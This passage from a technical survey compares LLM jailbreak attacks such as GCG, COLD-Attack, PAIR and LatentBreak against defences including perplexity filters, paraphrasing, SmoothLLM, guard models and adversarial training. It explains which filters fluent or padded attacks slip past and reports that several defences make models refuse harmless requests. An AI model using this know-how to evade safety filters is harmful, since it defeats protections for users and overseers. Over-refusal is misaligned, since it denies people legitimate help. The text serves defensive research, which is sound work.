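| COLD-Attack, paraphrase | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| PAIR and TAP | Usually | Yes | Often |

Guo and colleagues note that fluency alone does not make an attack stealthy. They designed the paraphrase and bridge settings partly so that a defender could not stop the attack just by cutting off the end of the prompt.

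*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a defence that deletes tokens from a prompt one at a time, up to a set number, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. The prompt passes only if all versions pass. If the attack is a suffix, one of the versions is the bare request, which the filter should recognise. However, a harmless prompt must also pass every check. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and the prompt went through 21 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. The real figure would be lower, because a filter tends to make the same decision on nearly identical texts. The method is less useful against a paraphrase, since deleting words does not restore the original request.

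*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* also tries to locate the changed part of a prompt, using each token's probability and context.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses a language model to compute how probable each token of a prompt is, given the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

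The filter blocks the prompt if this number is above a threshold.

Suppose a request has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20. Its perplexity is 20. A random suffix adds 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20,000. The average negative logarithm is then

(10 × 3.00 + 20 × 9.90) / 30 = 7.60

This gives a perplexity of about 2,000, a hundred times that of the request alone. If the suffix were an ordinary sentence whose tokens each had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be about 26.

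Suppose the random suffix appears in a prompt of 500 tokens, and the other 480 each have a probability of 1/20. The average falls to 3.27 and the perplexity to about 26, the same as with the ordinary sentence. The suffix is as improbable as before, but the long text around it hides it from a filter that averages over the whole prompt. Measuring perplexity in short windows avoids this, because a window of 10 tokens inside the suffix still has a perplexity of 20,000.

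GCG's prompts are short enough for a simple perplexity filter to work. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 of them and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Excluding prompts whose suffix was still GCG's starting text, all scored above 200. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. For each of the five models tested, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed, and none passed when the filter checked perplexity in 10-token windows. PGD's suffixes would probably do no better, because its basic loss doesn't favour likely text.

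Ordinary users also write improbable text. Alon and Kamfonas compared the attacks with about 175,000 harmless prompts, some of which had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These included very short messages, program code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English. When they gave a classifier the length of the prompt as well as its perplexity, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like ordinary text.

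In the *Baseline Defenses* tests, the filters flagged an average of 6% of harmless instructions when they measured perplexity over the whole prompt and 9% when they measured it in windows. These rates don't support the claim in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which recommends perplexity filters for their low rate of false alarms because legitimate prompts are rarely improbable. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the filter flags 6% of the rest, it raises about 600 false alarms for every attack it catches. Instead of blocking flagged prompts outright, a provider could check them more closely, as *Baseline Defenses* suggests.

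Perplexity is also a weak indicator of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example measured with GPT-2, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Reversing the opinion to "This film is bad" raises the perplexity to 237, while the typo in "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045.

### How fluent attacks fare against perplexity filters

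When GCG also had to keep perplexity low in the *Baseline Defenses* tests, its success rate fell to or below that of the same requests with no attack. The paper warned that better text optimisers might change this. COLD-Attack, published five months later, was such an optimiser, because its fluency energy lowers perplexity during the search.

Guo and colleagues tested perplexity thresholds from 20 to 60, and most of COLD-Attack's prompts passed at 60. Even 60 is strict, since it would block some bare AdvBench requests, which have a perplexity above 100. A provider could not lower it much further without rejecting a large share of normal messages.

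A perplexity of 60 is meaningful only relative to the model that computed it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. This may partly explain why COLD-Attack's prompts scored so much higher in Zhou and colleagues' test with GPT-2 than in the original test with Vicuna.

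A prompt with a low average perplexity can still contain a few improbable words. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras et al., 2025) therefore moved a 10-token window along each prompt one token at a time and used the highest perplexity in any window as the score. *Baseline Defenses* had cut prompts into separate chunks, which can split an odd phrase in two. In the earlier example, a chunk with five ordinary tokens and five random ones would have a perplexity of about 630, while a sliding window would eventually cover only random tokens and score 20,000.

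Mura and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests before and after filtering. AutoDAN here is the attack that starts from human-written jailbreaks.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B, before | Vicuna 13B, after | Qwen 7B, before | Qwen 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 34.0% | 34.0% | 43.4% | 42.8% |
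| GCG | 89.9% | 0% | 79.3% | 0% |
| GBDA | 6.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 0% | 61.6% | 0% |
| PAIR | 66.0% | 18.9% | 56.6% | 18.9% |
| TAP | 70.0% | 14.5% | 69.8% | 20.1% |
| LatentBreak | 74.8% | 66.7% | 87.4% | 83.7% |

GBDA searches over mixtures of tokens, like PGD. On Mistral 7B, where it worked better, filtering reduced its success rate from 79.9% to 0%. Filtering also reduced the success rates of PAIR and TAP, to below that of the unchanged request. This is more surprising, because their prompts are written in ordinary language. Mura and colleagues attribute the drop to length. The prompts were about six to seven times as long as the requests, which leaves more room for an unusual phrase.

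LatentBreak, Mura and colleagues' own attack, keeps the request short and in everyday words, and filtering lowered its success rate by only a few points on these two models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the most recent model tested, it succeeded on 9.4% of requests after filtering, while GCG, GBDA and AutoDAN scored zero before and after filtering. Mura and colleagues did not run PAIR or TAP on that model.

The 600 prompts used to measure false alarms came from collections of instructions and conversations, and the 0.5% rate corresponds to three of them. A sample with more code or mathematics might have required a higher threshold, which would have let more attacks pass. Mura and colleagues did not test COLD-Attack. Its prompts are short, so averaging hides less than it does in a long template, but a sliding window might still detect an awkward phrase or an unfinished sentence.

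Other studies also find that perplexity separates readable attacks from unreadable ones, not harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a different problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads for the user. In that study, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text.

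A filter could look for something other than improbable words. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measure how uncertain the model is about each next token before it appears:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. H is 0.80 if the model gives tea, cake and plum probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and 0.11 if it gives them (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). When H is high, an attacker has more tokens to choose from without making the text less fluent, so a fluent suffix may contain a stretch of unusually high entropy.

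Their detector uses the entropy of the fixed system message as a baseline and keeps a running total of how far each later token's entropy exceeds it. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. Suppose the alarm threshold is 4. Excesses of 3, −1, −1 and −1 bring the total to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so there is no alarm. Six tokens in a row with an excess of 0.8 bring it to 4.8, which raises the alarm. The detector therefore responds to a lasting rise in entropy but not to a single strange word. It needs no training, but it relies on a change in entropy, so it seems better suited to detecting suffixes than requests that the attacker has reworded from the first word.

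### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A provider can also paraphrase every prompt and have the model answer the paraphrase. The paraphrase should keep the request's meaning but not the exact tokens that a gradient search selected. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this defense against GCG, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the prompts.

| Model | GCG | GCG after paraphrasing | Request alone |
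|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It made little difference on Alpaca because that model answered 95% of the requests even without an attack. The small drop in attack success on Alpaca occurred because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned an apology.

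The defence lowered the models' scores on a test of ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%. It can also be attacked. With white-box access to the paraphrasing model, the researchers found an input that made the model reproduce a gibberish string exactly. Such an attack is much harder if the provider keeps the paraphrasing model private.

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase COLD-Attack's prompts, and some of them still worked. We would expect this if part of a prompt's effect comes from its meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. For the same reason, paraphrasing should be a weak defence against a persuasive story generated by PAIR.

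A milder change leaves the text as it is but splits it into different tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". *Baseline Defenses* found that random splits reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not help on Falcon. On Vicuna, the splits also raised the success rate of requests without a GCG suffix from 6% to 11%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens.

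SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It may insert characters, swap them for others or replace a continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a majority vote decides whether the prompt counts as an attack. Suppose there are five copies. If the jailbreak survives the changes in each copy with a probability of 0.2, the chance that it survives in at least three is

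10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

If an attack survives in each copy with a probability of 0.8, it survives the vote with a probability of 0.94. The vote almost eliminates fragile attacks but gives little protection against sturdy ones. Gibberish suffixes tend to be fragile because their effect depends on exact tokens. People and models can usually still read a sentence with a few typing errors. The defence also has to run the model once for every copy.

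### Checking the reply

In RAIN, another 2023 defence, the model evaluates its own reply while writing it. If the text looks harmful, the model goes back and tries a different continuation. This requires no extra training, but it is limited by how well the model can recognise harmful text.

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for this purpose, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a similar service. Guo and colleagues gave both classifiers only the replies to COLD-Attack's suffix prompts. The table shows the attack success rate after this screening.

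| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| OpenAI moderation | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM | 76% | 60% | 56% | 66% |
| RAIN | 94% | 88% | 80% | 56% |
| Llama Guard | 42% | 38% | 32% | 40% |

Llama Guard was the strongest defence on all four models, and OpenAI's moderation service had almost no effect on three of them. RAIN helped most on Llama 2, perhaps because that model's safety training was the most thorough and so made it the best at evaluating its own text. SmoothLLM lowered COLD-Attack's success rate by 24 to 36 percentage points. Guo and colleagues suggest that the prompts survive random changes because they are meaningful. This is plausible, but they did not test GCG against SmoothLLM for comparison.

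All of these figures come from phrase matching. This is a particular problem for SmoothLLM, because a model given a damaged prompt may produce a confused answer that neither refuses nor helps. It also matters for the guard models, which should let harmless replies through.

GPT-4's verdicts in the main experiment can be used to estimate how many harmful replies got past Llama Guard. On Vicuna, GPT-4 judged 43 of the 50 replies harmful and 7 harmless. Llama Guard let 21 replies through, so even if these included all 7 harmless ones, the other 14 were harmful, which is 28% of the requests. The same calculation gives a minimum of 22% on Guanaco and Mistral and 6% on Llama 2. The maximum for each model is the figure in the table, which is 40% for Llama 2. These estimates assume that both tests used the same replies, which seems likely because the success rates without a defence are identical.

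Llama Guard also missed nearly half of the successful jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' comparison with human judges, so its misses here may not be specific to COLD-Attack. But COLD-Attack got more replies past Llama Guard than GCG did on every model, with 42% against 20% on Vicuna and 40% against 34% on Llama 2. The fluency of the prompts can't have affected Llama Guard directly, because it read only the replies. The replies to COLD-Attack may have been milder or less complete.

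On Llama 2, the version of AutoDAN that writes one token at a time did better than COLD-Attack, with 62%. Guo and colleagues suspect that less natural sentences get past Llama Guard more easily. Since Llama Guard did not see the prompts, a simpler explanation is that some of the replies were off topic and harmless, a fault they report for AutoDAN. By the same calculation as before, harmless replies could account for at most 16 of the 31 replies that passed, or about half.

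Guo and colleagues did not report how often a guard model recognises COLD-Attack's prompts. This omission is important because the suffix setting leaves the original request intact, so a classifier that recognises the request alone has a good chance of recognising it when a fluent sentence follows.

The target models had no system message, and adding one would probably have lowered several of the attack's success rates. However, the set-up favoured the defences in that COLD-Attack's search did not account for SmoothLLM, RAIN or the guard models. An attacker who knew about a defence could include it in the search, and *Foundational Challenges* calls for testing defences against such adaptive attacks before anyone relies on them.

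### Newer guards and natural-language attacks

SmoothLLM, RAIN and the original Llama Guard all date from 2023, so COLD-Attack's results against them are weak evidence of how it would perform against current filters. Later studies did not repeat that test, but they show which kinds of filter fluent text can evade.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. A perplexity filter that stopped GCG missed these suffixes. Natural wording gave no such advantage against a filter that checked the meaning of the reply, but trying several different prompts still helped. COLD-Attack produces eight varied prompts for each request, so it could give an attacker the same benefit.

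A guard model may also be able to detect LatentBreak's prompts. Mura and colleagues accepted a new wording only if GPT-4o mini judged that it kept the intent of the original request, so at least one ordinary language model could still recognise requests that the target model no longer refused. This suggests that the attack avoids the target's refusals without concealing what it asks for. It doesn't prove that a guard model would have flagged the prompts, because recognising that two requests mean the same thing is easier than deciding whether one of them is harmful.

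A story that never states the request is harder for a prompt filter to detect, because each sentence can be harmless by itself. The reply still has to contain the information the attacker wants. *Foundational Challenges* describes checking the output as a very strong baseline where harmful output is easy to identify, but also cites the objection that a sufficiently resourceful attacker should be able to get around such added layers.

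How many harmful replies a filter misses depends heavily on its classifier. Filtering replies is the same task as judging whether a jailbreak succeeded, and in Gao's comparison of judges, a classifier trained for that task missed far fewer harmful replies than general chat models did. A deployed filter may miss more than that classifier did in the comparison, because live traffic contains subjects and attacks that the filter has not seen in training.

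A guard model is also a neural network, so an attacker can search for inputs that fool it if its weights are public. *Claudini* showed this with attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, where the user writes the guard's input. A filter on replies is harder to attack this way, because the attacker would need a prompt that makes the target model both answer the request and write text that the guard accepts.

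## Training and testing models against gradient attacks

Geisler and colleagues justified publishing PGD partly by its value for adversarial training, and Guo and colleagues suggested using COLD-Attack's prompts to fine-tune models and design safeguards. No published defence is known to train on either attack, although one may exist. Most later training methods instead perturb a model's internal vectors, which takes far less computation. These methods cut the success rates of common attacks to a few per cent, but they also make models refuse more harmless requests, and stronger attacks might still succeed.

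### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training trains a model on attacks against itself. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal for language models in a form equivalent to

minimise over the weights θ: the average over requests x of [ the maximum over attacked prompts x′ of C(θ, x′) ]

Here C is the probability that the model complies with the harmful request. The inner step searches for the version of the request that maximizes C under the current weights. The outer step changes the weights so that the model refuses that version.

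Suppose the model that refuses to give plum cake recipes gives one 60% of the time with suffix A and 20% of the time with suffix B. The inner step picks A. Training on A lowers A's success rate to 5%, but B still works 20% of the time, so B is now the worst case, which the next inner step should find. The search therefore has to run repeatedly as the weights change. In practice it finds only an approximate maximum, so training repairs only the weaknesses that the search finds.

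### Why the inner attack has to be cheap

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced alongside HarmBench, used GCG for the inner step. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that each R2D2 attack took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, which matches five GCG steps with 512 candidates each. The paper's method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs 10 forward and 10 backward passes per attack. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2, although R2D2's batch was four times as large.

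A CAT run makes 780 updates with 64 examples each, or 49,920 attacks. The table gives the estimated time for that many attacks on one processor, based on the running times reported for each method.

| Inner attack | Time per request | Time for 49,920 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, including the weight updates | 0.05 seconds | 42 minutes |
| PGD | 60 seconds | 35 days |
| COLD-Attack | 20 minutes | 1.9 years |
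| GCG, full search | 3.2 hours | 18 years |

These figures are rough because the processors differed. COLD-Attack also produces eight prompts per search, and using all of them would reduce its total to about three months. R2D2 avoids the full computation of GCG by shortening the search and keeping each attack for several training steps. PGD could do the same, since five of its steps need only about 15 passes, but it is unclear whether so few steps would keep its prompts effective as the model changes.

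Stephan Günnemann co-wrote both the PGD paper and the CAT paper, which appeared three months later and cites PGD only as related work. Although the group knew the token-level attack well, it chose one that needs less compute for training.

### Training on embedding perturbations

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, from 2023, had already described embedding attacks as considerably more powerful than attacks on text. They never have to return to real tokens, so a few gradient steps can be enough. CAT adds a small vector to the embedding of every token in a harmful request, with a maximum length of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's. Ten gradient steps adjust these vectors, together called δ, to make a harmful target response more likely. The outer step then changes the weights to lower

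L = −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(target | x + δ) + utility loss

If the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and the target 0.5, the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, they add up to 0.51 − 2.30 = −1.79. The second term could fall without limit, so CAT almost stops rewarding decreases beyond a cutoff. The utility loss trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it from refusing everything. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations because it penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

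Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with GCG, PAIR and the AutoDAN that starts from human-written jailbreaks. CAT lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on every model, although none of these attacks had appeared in training. PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3 and Mistral. With CAPO, Phi-3 resisted every attack, but the test had only 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 7%.

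A control experiment supports the method, since the same fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and concludes that embedding attacks can substitute for GCG, which takes more compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

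The training also taught models to react to the form of a request. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording got it to answer harmful requests too. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same tendency in their models, though CAT refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2. Common benchmarks can miss this problem because they leave out the chat template, and the model may not refuse without it.

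Later methods still use the embedding attack but change other parts of training. *MixAT* (2025) adds attacks on actual tokens, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives harder examples more weight. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why training on vectors that don't correspond to any text protects against typed prompts. It proves that in linear transformers, a simplified model, allowing larger perturbations during training lowers a bound on the error under token attacks. This makes the effect plausible in real models but doesn't guarantee it.

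### Covering more prompts and recovering from a bad start

Embedding perturbations stay close to the original request, but an attacker can also rewrite it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone puts the request into the past tense or another language. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), therefore trains on a wider set of requests. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write prompts that would fit a given harmful reply. DAT generates 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and keeps the 16 per behaviour that work best on the target model. CAT then perturbs the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts. Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than with earlier methods on Llama 3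 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a weakness that more varied prompts do not repair. A model can learn to open with a refusal without learning to turn back once it has started to comply. If a is the probability of a compliant opening and r the probability of recovering from it, then

probability of compliance = a × (1 − r)

With a = 0.01 and r = 0, the model complies 1% of the time and looks safe. If a suffix raises a to 0.5, the model complies 50% of the time. With r = 0.9, it would comply with the same suffix only 5% of the time. Recovery is especially relevant to PGD and COLD-Attack, because minimizing their attack loss raises the probability of an affirmative opening.

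Ordinary training uses a fixed refusal as the target, so the model gets little training on what to write after "Sure, here is a recipe". In adversarial self-distillation, the model writes its own reply to an attacked prompt. A frozen copy of the model receives the original request without the attack, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse, and computes the next-token probabilities at every position of that reply. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model can learn to stop complying partway through a reply.

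Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often with their method than with DAT on both models they tested, and that Qwen recovered more often after compliant openings of every length. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, but the model still refused too many harmless requests.

### Circuit breakers and fail-closed alignment

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes circuit breakers as training that steers activations associated with harmful output towards nonsensical text. In principle, this should work regardless of how the attacker produced those activations. But GCG did far better against this defence with the REINFORCE objective than with the usual target, so much of the apparent protection came from testing the defence with an unsuitable attack objective.

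Coalson and Hong start from the refusal direction described earlier. They found that removing this one direction from a model's activations is often enough to stop it refusing, and that six different jailbreak methods all weaken it. Fail-closed alignment tries to give the model several independent ways to refuse:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Remove this direction and all earlier ones from the activations on harmful requests.
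3. Fine-tune the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. Repeat, up to ten times.

If an activation is (3, 2, 1) and the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the model has to refuse using (0, 2, 1) in the first round and (0, 0, 1) in the second. After Llama 3 8B was trained this way, removing all ten directions raised the ASR on plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. The ASR rose to 97% when each training round had removed only the newest direction.

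Coalson and Hong compared their method with CAT and three other defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the network's activations. DeepRefusal removes one refusal direction at random places during training. Augmented refusal training uses examples in which a harmful opening turns into a refusal. The table shows unweighted averages over the five models. The last column is the share of 50 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the XSTest collection that the models answered.

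| Defence | GCG | PAIR | All six attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 23.9% | 28.4% | 92% |
| Augmented refusal training | 17.3% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 59% |
| CAT | 6.0% | 17.7% | 4.5% | 46% |
| LAT | 2.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 61% |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3% | 10.9% | 3.3% | 60% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 80% |

CAT protects well against GCG but much less against PAIR's rewording. On Llama 2, PAIR's success rate rose from 11% to 31% after CAT. CAT also halved the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models answered, a much larger drop than its own paper suggests. But the CAT models still answered about 95% of 1,000 ordinary instructions, so CAT mostly reduces answers to requests that resemble harmful ones.

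Fail-closed alignment has the best averages, although its lead over LAT across the six attacks could be due to chance. Its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably helped it in the last column. It uses no jailbreak prompts in training, but Coalson and Hong used five of the six attacks to choose the final version of each model. They did not use GCG for this, so the drop from 44.2% to 1.7% under GCG is the best evidence that the protection extends to new attacks.

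The protected models are still vulnerable to some attacks. FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request, succeeded 21.5% of the time on the protected Gemma 2 9B. When the attacker could write the first 5 to 25 tokens of the reply, the protected Llama 3 8B complied 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, although attacks through the prompt alone had an average ASR of only 0.5%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe this weakness. A user of an ordinary chat window can't write the start of the reply, but a suffix that makes the same opening likely might have a similar effect.

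### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

An attack can fail because no working prompt exists within its limits, or because the search did not find one. If PGD reaches a low loss on its mixtures of tokens but not on real prompts, the obstacle is probably rounding the mixtures to single tokens. If an embedding attack succeeds where a token attack fails, the model is still vulnerable through its continuous inputs, and a better search might find a working prompt, though one may not exist.

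The fixed affirmative target may also be a poor match for the defence. A model that has learned to recover can begin with "Sure" and then refuse, so a low loss no longer means the jailbreak succeeded.

In Coalson and Hong's test, GCG succeeded on only 17.5% of requests against the original, undefended Llama 3 8B. GCG with the REINFORCE objective reached 73% on the same model in 2025 experiments by Geisler and colleagues. The two tests used different requests, but the gap suggests that ordinary GCG was a weak attack on this model. Its 1% success rate after fail-closed training is therefore weak evidence that the defense would stop a stronger attack.

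*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences which block a fixed set of attacks generally fail against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What a sound test reports

A report should state the number of steps, candidates and restarts used in an attack, and preferably the success rate at several points during it, because stopping early can make a model look safer. Best-of-N, which repeatedly sends randomly misspelled versions of a request, succeeded on 8.4% of requests against the fail-closed Llama 2 after 1,200 attempts and on 14% after 7,200.

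Tests need several types of attack because protection against one may not carry over to another, as CAT's results with GCG and PAIR show. Attacks that search for a prompt should run against the defended model itself. Coalson and Hong did this with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, but their other three attacks did not adapt to the defence. They do not list PGD or COLD-Attack among their main tests, and neither do Hu and colleagues or Xhonneux and colleagues.

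A faster gradient attack could be useful here. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project took 5,200 hours of processor time, of which about 80% went into generating attacks and 6% into training. GCG was so slow that they cut its test set from 200 requests to 100 for Qwen. PGD might make larger tests practical if it first proves effective on the undefended model.

A report should also give the exact system message and chat template. A default system message alone can sharply lower an attack's success rate, as it did for COLD-Attack on Llama 2. Tests of usefulness should use the same settings as tests of safety. Otherwise, a model could score well on ordinary questions in one mode but refuse them in the mode people use.

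The judge needs a known error rate, and a judge that guided the search should not also decide the final score. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) simplifies judging by training models never to output the word "purple" and then attacking them to make them output it, so anyone can check the result. The test can expose a weak defence without any harmful text, but a defence that enforces this simple rule wouldn't show that a model can recognise harmful requests in general.

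Finally, the number of requests and the number of replies per prompt both affect the result. If an attack succeeds on none of 200 requests, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 2% of the time, a single reply will usually be harmless, but 50 replies will include at least one harmful one about 64% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore sample several replies for each attack. They also include the unmodified request as one of the attacks.
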